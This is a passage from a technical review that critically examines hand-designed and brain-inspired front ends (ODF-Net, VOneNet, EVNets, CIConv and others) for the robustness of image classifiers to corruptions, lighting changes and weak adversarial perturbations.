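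Patel and colleagues argue that ODF-Net's gains come on corruptions that destroy local appearance but leave coarse structure, as expected of a network that relies on shape. That explanation fits glass blur and pixelation, but it doesn't fit the results from Qiu and colleagues. Their shape-trained network did worse than their texture-trained one on every blur and beat it by 11 points on fog, which is nearly the reverse of ODF-Net's pattern. The two studies use different baselines, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make ODF-Net's pattern poor evidence that shape is responsible for its gains.

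Late fusion scored 1.4 points higher than early fusion. Patel and colleagues suggest that edge features interfere if they arrive before the ordinary branch has formed stable features of its own. However, the early-fusion result had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three training runs, and it rose to 75.7%, level with late fusion, after the addition of a gate, which lets the edge branch scale the main features up or down. There is stronger evidence that the classifier has to receive the edge features themselves, because gates alone did clearly worse.

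### The missing last stage

ODF-Net drops ResNet-18's last stage, which holds about 8.4 million of the ResNet's 11.2 million parameters, and replaces it with an edge branch and joint layers that hold 1.4 million. The control that Patel and colleagues say is needed is a network with the same shortened ResNet and joint layers but no edge branch, because the joint layers are also new.

The gate-only networks come closest to isolating the effect of removing the last stage. They also lack that stage, and their edge features reach the classifier only by rescaling other features. They beat the full ResNet-18 by about two points on corrupted images and were slightly better on clean ones. If the gates did nothing, the missing stage would account for roughly a third of the 5.8-point gain, and the edge features and joint layers together would account for the rest, in unknown proportions.

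Two other studies give reason to suspect the last stage. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to the output of each layer. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and by 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. Those figures are close to ODF-Net's 5.8 and 2.3 with ResNet-18, even though Uselis and Oh used no edge filter. The match may be a coincidence, because they fitted these classifiers to corrupted pictures, which ODF-Net never saw. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds something similar in a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Its last layers were best on pictures like those in training, and its middle layers became more useful as the pictures differed more from the training ones.

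The ResNet-50 results raise the same suspicion. On clean CIFAR-100 pictures, ResNet-50 scored 59.2%, below the smaller ResNet-18's 62.4%. Patel and colleagues take ODF-Net-50's 62.4% as a sign that the edge branch contributes useful information. But if a larger network does worse than a smaller one, removing most of its parameters may help regardless of what replaces them. Patel and colleagues trained every network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, without the usual random crops and flips. Qiu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 74.8% on corrupted ones, almost as much as ODF-Net.

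Patel and colleagues also compared each network's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of a picture. ODF-Net's features changed less, especially in the deepest layer. But that layer is at a different depth in the two networks, so this comparison has the same confound as the accuracy comparison.

### Why would edge filters help against noise?

Derivative filters amplify noise, as the Sobel calculation showed, yet ODF-Net's results on Gaussian noise are among its best. Three steps in the edge branch could explain this, and they don't contribute equally.

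Averaging the colour channels helps a little. If each channel has its own random error, the grey image has about 58% as much noise as any one channel, while an edge that appears in all three keeps its full height. For a step of 10 grey levels in noise of 10, the Sobel response stays at 40 while its noise falls from about 35 to 20. This gives hand-designed features no special advantage, because an ordinary first layer can learn the same average.

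The smoothing in the diffusion blocks probably helps less than their name suggests. With weights of 0.52 and 0.12, it would reduce independent noise to 57% of its size. But the noise in neighbouring Sobel responses isn't independent, because the filters overlap, and their absolute values don't average to zero, as happens with HOG in flat areas. Each block also adds the unsmoothed map back at the end, and its learned 3 by 3 filters could do this much smoothing by themselves.

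Dividing each map by its average looks more promising. Suppose a tenth of the pixels lie on edges and have a response of 100, while the rest have a response of 0. The average is 10, so division reduces the edges to 10. If noise raises the flat pixels to 20, the average rises to 28, and division gives 3.6 for the edges and 0.7 for the flat pixels. Edges are five times as strong as noise with or without the division. But division keeps the map's average at 1, whereas noise would otherwise make it 2.8 times its clean value. The later layers' scales were set during training on clean pictures, so these layers may work better when their input has its usual strength. Mummadi and colleagues' retuning experiment supports this, because adjusting scales and offsets alone recovered 21 points on speckle noise.

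None of this would help much with impulse noise, which turns isolated pixels black or white. A single wrong pixel changes the Sobel responses at all eight of its neighbours, and smoothing spreads the error further, whereas a median filter would have removed it. Of the three noise types, impulse noise showed the smallest gain in every column, and in one column it showed a loss. Patel and colleagues did not test ODF-Net without the division or without the smoothing, and they report the gate-only networks' results only as averages. The shortened ResNet, rather than the edge branch, may therefore have produced much of the improvement on noise.

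### Why would they hurt in fog?

Patel and colleagues attribute the fog result to fog changing brightness and contrast gradually across the whole image, which leaves texture visible. A texture-reliant network would then lose nothing, so the edge branch would have nothing to recover. This could explain a gain of zero, as with brightness, but ODF-Net lost 3.6 points on fog. The loss is more surprising because Sobel filters respond weakly to gradual changes and should remove much of a smooth haze.

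Other methods show a similar trade-off. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training networks on noisy or adversarial pictures improved their results on noise and many blurs but worsened them on fog and contrast. Its explanation is that noise is mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine detail, while fog and contrast changes are in low ones. Training against noise therefore makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on the coarse variation that fog disturbs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that there is no equally simple remedy for low-frequency corruptions, because randomly disturbing the low frequencies during training made fog results worse.

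ODF-Net fits this pattern except on contrast, where it gained. Dividing by the average may explain the gain, because it cancels a uniform loss of contrast. The benchmark's fog is a patchy synthetic cloud that weakens some edges more than others and adds faint gradients. A single average for the whole picture can't correct this unevenness, and when the real edges are weak, dividing by it amplifies the cloud's gradients too.

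This is a guess, and the missing last stage could also be the cause. Fog seems unlikely to be hard for shape-based recognition in general, because Geirhos and colleagues' network trained only on repainted pictures matched the ordinary one on fog (66.0 against 66.1), even though it was 16 points worse on clean photographs.

### Edges without colour

With changes of colour, the benefit of an edge formula is easier to trace. Le replaced the first layer of ordinary networks with edge-detection units, which compute

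$$o=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,\big|w\cdot(p_c-\bar p_c)\big|+b.$$

Here $p_c$ is a small patch of colour channel $c$ and $\bar p_c$ is its average. Subtracting the average cancels any offset in a channel. All channels share one learned pattern $w$, so a unit responds to the same shape in each, and each channel has a positive weight $\alpha_c$. The absolute value makes a change from dark to light count the same as one from light to dark.

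Le tested the networks on photographic negatives and on pictures with shifted hues and saturation. Le also compared the units against colour augmentation, which randomly shifts the colours of the training pictures. VGG is a plain deep CNN, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network | Clean | Negative | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
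| with edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| with colour augmentation | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| with both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| with edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| with colour augmentation | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| with both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

The very good results on negatives follow from the formula. A negative reverses the sign of every difference between pixels, and the absolute value removes the sign. Shifted colours are a fairer test, because the formula doesn't cancel them exactly. The units raised accuracy on colour-shifted pictures by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by under three on Tiny ImageNet, but colour augmentation alone did better on both. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the units to augmentation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on shifted pictures and also lowered it on clean ones.

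Le's work also shows that an ordinary network, VGG-16, learns by itself to detect edges across colours, but in a later layer than the textbook account suggests. A single standard neuron could not tell coloured edges from random noise, but three filters followed by a second layer did so with 99.9% accuracy. In a trained VGG-16, no neuron in the second layer exceeded 63% accuracy on this task, while the best in the third layer exceeded 90% for most angles.

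### Counting the holes in a digit

Shape features suit handwritten characters because these have almost no texture. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* combines HOG with Zernike moments, which summarise how the ink is spread over a disc, and a descriptor that records the holes in a character, such as the two in an 8. The system turns each descriptor into a vector of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and picks the class whose stored vectors match best.

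On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the system scored 97.7% on clean images and a small CNN scored 99.1%. With Gaussian noise at a tenth of the brightness range, the system scored 88.8% and the CNN fell to 11.4%, about chance. With larger patches of the digit blanked out, the system scored 86.3% and the CNN 81.9%, a more believable gap.

The CNN's complete failure is suspicious because noise of that size hardly obscures a white digit on black. The CNN may be reacting to a change in the input's overall statistics. The other system turns every pixel black or white before it finds outlines and holes. If the threshold is halfway up the brightness range, noise must shift a pixel by five standard deviations to flip it, so thresholding alone would remove nearly all of this noise. The natural comparison would have been a CNN trained and tested on thresholded images. On handwritten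 letters, both systems performed close to chance when the characters were shrunk by a quarter, even though the outline and hole descriptors are designed to ignore changes of size.

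## Do front ends modelled on early vision do better?

Patel and colleagues chose ODF-Net's 16 angles and its smoothing weight themselves. Such numbers can also be measured in an animal that sees well. Neuroscientists have recorded from single cells in monkeys for decades, and they describe those cells with Gabor filters, differences between a narrow blur and a wide one, and division by local contrast, which are all classical image-processing operations. A front end built from these operations is still hand-designed, because training doesn't adjust its formulas.

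*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives one reason to copy biology: many mammals have Gabor-like cells from an early age, with little visual experience, so object recognition probably builds on them.

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) to the primary visual cortex (V1). Cells in the retina and LGN respond mainly to small spots, while cells in V1 respond mainly to edges and stripes at particular angles.

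### VOneNet: a Gabor bank with noise

The best-known front end of this kind imitates V1. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first block of an ordinary CNN with fixed filters. Their network, VOneNet, works as follows:

1. Apply 512 Gabor filters, each to a single colour channel. The angles, stripe widths and window sizes are random draws from distributions measured in monkeys.
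2. For half of the filters, set negative outputs to zero, as V1's "simple cells" do. For the other half, imitate "complex cells" by combining each filter's sine and cosine versions.
3. Add random noise to every output, with a variance equal to the output itself. The number of spikes that a real neuron fires varies in roughly this way.
4. Compress the 512 channels with a small trained layer, and pass them to the rest of the CNN, which is trained as usual.

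The noise is large and is added during both training and testing. Dapello and colleagues scaled the outputs to an average of 0.324, the average number of spikes a V1 cell fires in 25 milliseconds. Noise with a variance of 0.324 has a standard deviation of 0.57, almost twice the average output. Any single output is therefore unreliable, and later layers have to combine many.

Dapello and colleagues assumed that every picture spans 8 degrees of the visual field, a number that doesn't come from recordings. They needed it because neuroscientists measure stripes in cycles per degree, and a picture file has no size in degrees. The assumption fixes the width of each filter in pixels.

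They compared VOneNet on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and two specially trained ResNet-50s. The attacks in the last column were weak. Those that limited the change per pixel allowed at most one gray level out of 255.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | Common corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained on adversarial pictures | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
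| Trained on noisy and repainted pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

Dapello and colleagues reported an 18-point gain in the average of the last two columns, and 17.4 of those points come from the attacks. (The section on adversarial perturbations covers a later re-test of the attack result in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*.) Accuracy on corruptions rose by only 1.2 points, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 3.9. Training on noisy and repainted pictures raised accuracy on corruptions by 13.8 points and lowered it on clean pictures by 1.5.

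### What the noise does

The small average gain on corruptions combines large gains on some with large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelation and from 26.1% to 35.7% on glass blur, but it fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% on contrast. ODF-Net also improved on pixelation and glass blur and got worse on fog, but it improved on contrast.

The noise generator probably explains most of VOneNet's losses. An output of $a$ has noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a}$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also $\sqrt{a}$. Halving a picture's contrast halves $a$ and lowers the ratio by about 30%. Fog and low contrast therefore weaken the signal relative to the noise that the front end adds. When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise and retrained the network, accuracy rose by 12.0 points on fog and 10.0 on contrast, which almost cancels both losses.

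Dapello and colleagues also removed or changed the other parts, one at a time. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to the complete VOneNet:

| Change to the front end | Clean | Common corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters drawn uniformly, not from monkey data | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters for wide stripes | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
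| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

Without noise, the Gabor bank scores about 74.3% on clean images and 41.5% on corrupted ones. Both scores are higher than the complete VOneNet's, so the noise-free version is better for someone concerned about bad weather and cheap cameras.

The noise is essential against weak attacks, but it isn't sufficient. Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, which produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. When they switched off VOneNet's noise during the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in accuracy under attack remained, so the noise had changed what the later layers learned.

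### Do the filters have to match a monkey's?

Dapello and colleagues started from the finding that, across 30 CNNs, the networks whose features best predicted recordings from monkey V1 also tended to withstand weak attacks best ($r=0.85$). VOneNet's results are a reason for caution about this correlation, because the model predicts the recordings about equally well with and without noise, although its accuracy under attack differs by 30 points.

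In their own test, drawing the filters uniformly made little difference. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, found a larger effect. They put a noiseless VOneNet front end before a ResNet-18, trained it on Tiny ImageNet, and repeated each experiment with four random starting points. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was 22.1% for the plain ResNet-18, 21.8% with uniformly drawn filters and 23.9% with filters drawn from the monkey distributions. The monkey-based filters beat the uniform ones on every corruption. They report the difference as 8.72%, but this is relative, and the absolute difference is about two percentage points.

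The two versions contain different combinations of stripe width and window size. These properties are correlated in monkeys, but uniform sampling ignores the correlation, so it includes filters that respond to very fine stripes but have windows much narrower than one stripe. Barbulescu and colleagues found that such filters give the largest outputs and have the most influence on the next layer.

Those filters would be poor ones because a front end dominated by them passes on something close to the original pixels, including the noise. At the extreme of the range, the stripe period is 2.8 pixels and the window's standard deviation is a tenth of that, or 0.28 pixels, so the filter covers little more than one pixel. The cosine version of this filter mostly measures brightness, because its weights sum to about 82% of the window's total weight.

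This makes "necessary" in the paper's title too strong. The experiment shows only that the monkey distribution beats one alternative, which contains many nearly useless filters. An engineer might do as well without monkey data by leaving those filters out.

A V1-like first stage doesn't make the rest of the network brain-like. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how sharply a network's internal features bend as a scene changes. This curvature fell steadily from layer to layer in the other biologically inspired models it studied, but rose again in the later layers of networks with a VOneNet front end.

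### EVNets: adding the retina

VOneNet does not model the visual processing that comes before V1. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the retina's role in preprocessing. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) add a fixed "subcortical" stage before the Gabor bank to imitate the retina and LGN. They call the resulting networks EVNets, for Early Vision Networks.

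The first step imitates the eye's adaptation to light:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average over all pixels and all three colour channels. Apart from subtracting 1, this is gray-world normalisation with a single average for all three channels. It likewise cancels a gain but not an offset such as haze, and with only one average it cannot correct a change in the lamp's colour.

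The second step is a difference-of-Gaussians filter, which subtracts a wide, shallow bell curve from a narrow, tall one:

$$w(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_c^2}-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_s^2}.$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the height of the surround relative to the centre. The filter responds to a spot brighter than its surroundings, whatever the direction of the edges around it. Marr and Hildreth's theory of edge detection used much the same filter in 1980.

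Piper and colleagues use four versions in parallel. Three imitate the LGN's P cells, which respond to fine detail and compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. These three versions use radii of about 1.5 and 7 pixels. The fourth imitates M cells, which cover larger areas and ignore colour.

The third step divides each response by the typical strength of the responses around it:

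$$x_{\text{CN}}=\frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\Big(c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2\star w_{\text{CN}}}\Big)^{n}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{DoG}}$ is the output of the second step, $\star$ is convolution, and $w_{\text{CN}}$ is a Gaussian window. HOG rescales its blocks on the same principle, with the small constant $\varepsilon$ in place of $c_{50}$. But $c_{50}$ isn't small here, since for P cells $c_{50}$ and $n$ are both 1. If a response and its local average are both 0.2, the result is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. Doubling the contrast gives 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, so most of the change in contrast survives.

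Finally, the stage adds noise. Piper and colleagues also keep VOneNet's noise after the Gabor bank, and calibrate the two sources so that the total variance still equals the average output.

To set the constants, they showed moving stripes to the simulated cells and searched for values that reproduced six average properties of real LGN cells. The fit is uneven. The radius of the P cells' centre was 0.041 degrees, compared with 0.042 in the recordings, but the area over which a larger stimulus increases the response had a radius of 0.094 degrees instead of 0.236.

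### Better on noise, worse in snow and fog

Piper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with no front end, with a slightly modified VOneNet front end, and with the full EVNet front end. Each figure below averages three training runs. The last six rows cover pictures in other styles:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| All 15 corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
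| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| All five style collections | 33.4% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Cartoon | 51.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Drawing | 20.9% | 30.5% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Sketch | 23.3% | 23.1% | 22.7% |
| Stylized | 36.3% | 38.8% | 38.6% |

The EVNet front end raises accuracy by 3.1 points on corrupted pictures and lowers it by 5.0 on clean ones. On a mixture of the two, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about three-fifths of the pictures were corrupted.

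About two-thirds of the 3.1 points come from noise. Weather accuracy falls by 5.5 points. (The averages in the table add up only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so "weather" here means snow, frost and fog.)

An earlier version of the same idea did better on weather corruptions. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, tested a retina stage, a V1 stage and both together on Tiny ImageNet. With both stages before a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 30.1% on snow, from 24.8% to 30.2% on frost and from 20.7% to 25.3% on fog. That version had no noise generator, but it was also tested on smaller images and fewer classes, so the difference can't be attributed to the missing noise alone. The result does agree with what happened when Dapello and colleagues removed VOneNet's noise.

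Three of the five style collections, Cartoon, Drawing and Stylized, contain ImageNet photographs that software altered to look like cartoons, coloured-pencil drawings or paintings. The other two, ImageNet-R and Sketch, contain depictions made by people, such as paintings, toys and black-and-white sketches. EVNet gained 5.9 points on Cartoon, 13.0 on Drawing and 2.3 on Stylized. On the collections made by people, it gained 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and lost 0.6 on Sketch. Drawing accounts for more than half of the average gain. Pencil strokes resemble noise more than most changes of style do, which may be why a front end that helps with noise does so well there.

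On Sketch, EVNet recognised slightly fewer images than the ordinary ResNet-50, even though its shape bias was higher (48.9% against 18.8%). This fits poorly with the idea that a shape-biased network should do well whenever images lack texture.

The front end also helps on corrupted pictures when paired with other networks, but clean accuracy drops more. With EfficientNet-B0 as the back end, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 30.3% to 34.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.4%. With CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the visual system, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 18.0% to 21.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 53.2% to 44.7%.

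### Where the 9.3 points come from

Piper and colleagues summarise their results as a 9.3-point rise in a combined robustness score, from 26.8% to 36.1%. The score is the unweighted average of accuracy on attacks, corruptions and changes of style. Most of the rise comes from accuracy on attacks, which went up 20.0 points, from 8.3% to 28.3%, and so added 6.7 points to the average. Changes of style added about 1.6 points and corruptions about 0.9.

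The attacks that account for the 6.7 points are nearly all weak. The test measured perturbation size in three ways and used four strengths for each. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of a gray level, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 62.7%. At one gray level it rose from 0.4% to 38.8%, but at four it reached only 3.0%, and at 16 it was zero. The other two measures show the same pattern, and across all three, the two weakest strengths contribute about 94% of the gain in accuracy under attack.

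A different choice of strengths would therefore give a very different combined score. The comparison between EVNet and VOneNet, which are only 1.6 points apart on this score, also depends on that choice.

### Taking the front end apart

Piper and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the network twice for each. To save computing time, they tested these versions only at the two lowest strengths of each attack, so the figures in the last column are higher than those above.

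| Front end | Clean | Common corruptions | Changes of style | Weakest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 75.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 16.4% |
| Full EVNet | 70.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| Without P cells | 60.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
| Without M cells | 70.3% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| Without light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 55.1% |
| Without contrast normalisation | 70.7% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
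| Without subcortical noise | 72.6% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 48.5% |
| Without the Gabor block | 71.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 51.8% |

On ImageNet, removing the Gabor block, which is all that VOneNet contributed, makes little difference. Accuracy rises slightly on clean and corrupted images and falls by two points under attack. The two stages had seemed to complement each other on Tiny ImageNet, but that benefit did not carry over to ImageNet. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, Piper and colleagues' 2024 networks scored 22.0% on Tiny ImageNet with no front end, 24.3% with the V1 stage, 24.7% with the retina stage and 26.0% with both.

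Removing contrast normalisation changes almost nothing, perhaps because the large $c_{50}$ made it so mild for P cells. Without contrast normalisation, a small bright area on a dark background produced enormous values, because light adaptation divides by a tiny average. Piper and colleagues made light adaptation ignore very dark pixels to keep training stable, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing contrast normalisation.

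The version without subcortical noise has more noise after the Gabor block, to keep the total variance equal to the average output. The drop from 53.8% to 48.5% under attack therefore comes from moving the noise to a later point. Every version has some noise, so the table doesn't show how an EVNet would do on ImageNet with the fixed filters alone.

P cells matter most and are the only part that carries colour and the finest detail. Removing them raised the network's shape bias to 77.8%, the highest Piper and colleagues report for any version, but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by 7.0 points. Mummadi and colleagues had likewise found that more shape bias does not necessarily reduce errors on corrupted pictures.

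Resemblance to the brain does not predict robustness any better. In one test, Piper and colleagues scored how closely the responses of a network's first block match 22 properties of V1 cells. The full EVNet scored 0.826. Removing the P cells raised the score to 0.845 but reduced robustness. Removing the M cells lowered the score to 0.763 and left robustness unchanged. If matching V1 made these networks robust, robustness should have risen and fallen with the score.

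### With augmentation as well

Piper and colleagues also fine-tuned each trained network for another 50 passes through the training set using PRIME, a form of data augmentation that applies random transformations to the training images.

| Network | Clean | Common corruptions | Changes of style | Attacks, all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 28.3% |
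| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 14.3% |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 28.7% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 30.7% |

Adding the EVNet front end to PRIME raises the combined score by 6.2 points, and Piper and colleagues describe the gains from the two as cumulative. About 5.5 of the 6.2 points come from better results under attack. On common corruptions, the front end adds 2.8 points to the ordinary ResNet-50 in this table but only 0.6 once PRIME is in use. On changes of style, it adds 4.8 points without PRIME and 1.4 with it.

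This suggests that PRIME and the front end mostly fix the same mistakes, and that PRIME fixes more of them. PRIME raises accuracy on corrupted images by 13.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. The front end still adds resistance to weak attacks, against which PRIME alone does little.

The case for the subcortical stage is even weaker with PRIME. When both models use PRIME, VOneNet scores two points higher than EVNet on clean pictures and about the same on corruptions and changes of style. EVNet does better only under adversarial attack, by two points. Compared with PRIME alone, EVNet with PRIME scores 4.0 points lower on clean pictures and 0.6 points higher on corrupted ones, so adding EVNet would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 87% of a user's pictures were corrupted.

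## Do they help when lighting, equipment or picture style changes?

Most of the tests so far used synthetic corruptions. To show that a front end helps with a real-world change, such as nightfall or a new scanner, a study has to train under one condition, test under another, and compare the results with those of the same network without the front end. The clearest example concerns lighting.

### From day to night

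Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, trained networks on daytime pictures and tested them on night ones. "Zero-shot" means that training includes no night pictures at all, not even unlabelled ones. Their front end, CIConv, replaces the picture with a single edge map:

1. Mix red, green and blue into a brightness $E=0.06R+0.63G+0.27B$ and two colour measures, $E_\lambda$ (roughly red against blue) and $E_{\lambda\lambda}$ (roughly red and blue against green).
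2. Smooth each one with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, and compute its slope across and down the picture.
3. Divide all six slopes by the brightness at that pixel, and add up their squares.
4. Take the logarithm and standardise it over the picture.

In symbols,

$$W^2=\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{d\in\{x,y\}}\big(E_d^2+E_{\lambda d}^2+E_{\lambda\lambda d}^2\big),\qquad \mathrm{CIConv}=\frac{\log(W^2+\varepsilon)-\mu}{\tau},$$

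where $\mu$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm over the picture and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Training adjusts only $\sigma$.

Dimming the light reduces the slopes and the brightness in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. A step from 100 to 110 and the same step in a tenth of the light, from 10 to 11, both give a ratio of about 0.1. But noise of one gray level grows from 1% of the brightness to 10%, so the layer amplifies noise in dark areas. A larger $\sigma$ suppresses the noise but also removes detail.

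Step 4 alone would cancel a uniform dimming, because the logarithm turns the dimming factor into an added constant, which subtracting the mean removes. Dividing by brightness cancels lighting changes separately at each pixel, which matters when a street lamp lights one corner of the scene.

Lengyel and colleagues tested this on CODaN, a collection with ten classes of object. It has 1,000 daytime training pictures per class, and 300 test pictures per class for day and again for night. All the networks below are ResNet-18s:

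| Input or method | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Brightness only | 80.7% | 51.4% |
| Edges, without the division by brightness | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| Edges divided by brightness ($W$) | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| Edges that also ignore shading and lamp colour | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary colour, normalisation recomputed on test batches | 79.7% | 55.6% |
| Ordinary colour, trained without colour augmentation | 79.0% | 36.0% |
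| $W$, trained without colour augmentation | 79.7% | 53.6% |

The front end gained 11.4 points at night without losing any by day. Edges alone account for less than two of those points, so most of the gain comes from the division. Adding invariance to shading and lamp colour didn't help further. That version misses edges between weakly coloured surfaces and amplifies noise in the dark.

The benefits of colour augmentation and the front end overlap only partly. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and colour during training raised the ordinary network's night accuracy by 12.3 points. The front end added 17.6 points without this augmentation and 11.4 points with it. In most of the earlier comparisons with augmentation, the front end kept little of its advantage.

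Recomputing the normalisation statistics on each batch of test pictures recovered 7.2 points without a front end, much as Mummadi and colleagues found for noise and blur. But that method needs large test batches with roughly equal numbers of pictures from each class, while CIConv works on one picture at a time. CODaN's night pictures may also differ from its daytime ones in more than lighting, because Lengyel and colleagues assembled the dataset from three older collections, one of which contains only dark pictures.

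The CIConv front end also improved results on other tasks. One was labelling every pixel of a street scene, scored by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. For a network trained on 2,975 daytime pictures, CIConv raised the score from 34.1 to 41.6 on one set of night pictures and from 30.6 to 34.5 on another. The best methods that also trained on night pictures reached 49.4 and 42.5. For recognising places by day and night, CIConv raised mean average precision from 79.4 to 83.3 with a VGG network and from 85.0 to 88.3 with a ResNet-101. CLAHE, a classical contrast equaliser, scored 84.1 in the same comparison, slightly more than CIConv with the VGG.

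Lengyel and colleagues also tried feeding the network the edge map alongside the colour channels, which made performance worse. A network that still receives the colours can keep relying on whatever cues worked in daytime images.

### A later front end for the dark

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FRBNet*, start from a related idea, the ratio between two colour channels. If $m$ stands for shading, $\varphi$ for the light and $\rho$ for the surface, a pixel's red value is $m\,\varphi_R\,\rho_R$, and

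$$\log\frac{I_R}{I_G}=\log\frac{\varphi_R}{\varphi_G}+\log\frac{\rho_R}{\rho_G}.$$

This ratio keeps the colours of the lamp and the surface but not the shading or overall brightness. FRBNet then uses a Fourier transform to split the ratio into coarse and fine patterns, removes its average, and applies a small learned filter to the rest. For a single lamp, removing the average amounts to gray-world normalisation on logarithms. Learned layers combine the result with the original picture, and the whole module has about 9,000 parameters.

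With the module in front, a standard object detector's mean average precision rose from 71.0 to 74.9 on ExDark, a collection of dark photographs. The score of a detector for faces in the dark rose from 57.0 to 65.1, and the overlap score for night street scenes rose from 50.8 to 61.6. Only part of the gain came from the hand-derived channel ratio, since the learned filter without it accounted for 1.5 of the 3.9 points on ExDark and 5.0 of the 8.1 points on faces.

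Sun and colleagues say another part of the module, a Gaussian window, suppresses the slow variation that lamps cause. But by its formula, the window removes only the average and otherwise gives more weight to slow variation than to fine detail, so any further suppression must come from the learned filter.

The baseline for each network was the same network without the module, but these networks were both trained and tested on dark pictures. FRBNet therefore shows that a channel-ratio front end helps a network learn from dark pictures, but it provides no evidence about networks trained on daytime pictures.

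### Sixty-eight descriptors under ten conditions

In *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted Image Descriptors vs. Off-the-Shelf CNN-Based Features* (2019), Bello-Cerezo, Bianconi and colleagues compared 35 hand-designed descriptors with 33 sets of features from pretrained CNNs. They used nearest-neighbour matching in 46 tests drawn from 23 collections of colour textures. Some tests kept conditions steady, while others changed the lighting, rotation, scale or several of these at once.

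They also separated even textures, which look similar throughout the picture, from uneven ones. The table compares the top-ranked hand-designed descriptor under each condition with features from one network, ResNet-50. SIFT, like HOG, records gradient directions in small patches, and here the classifier counts how often each of a set of typical patches occurs.

| Texture and condition | Best hand-designed descriptor | Its accuracy | ResNet-50 |
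|---|---|---|---|
| Even, steady | Colour LBP | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Uneven, steady | Colour LBP | 82.1% | 87.9% |
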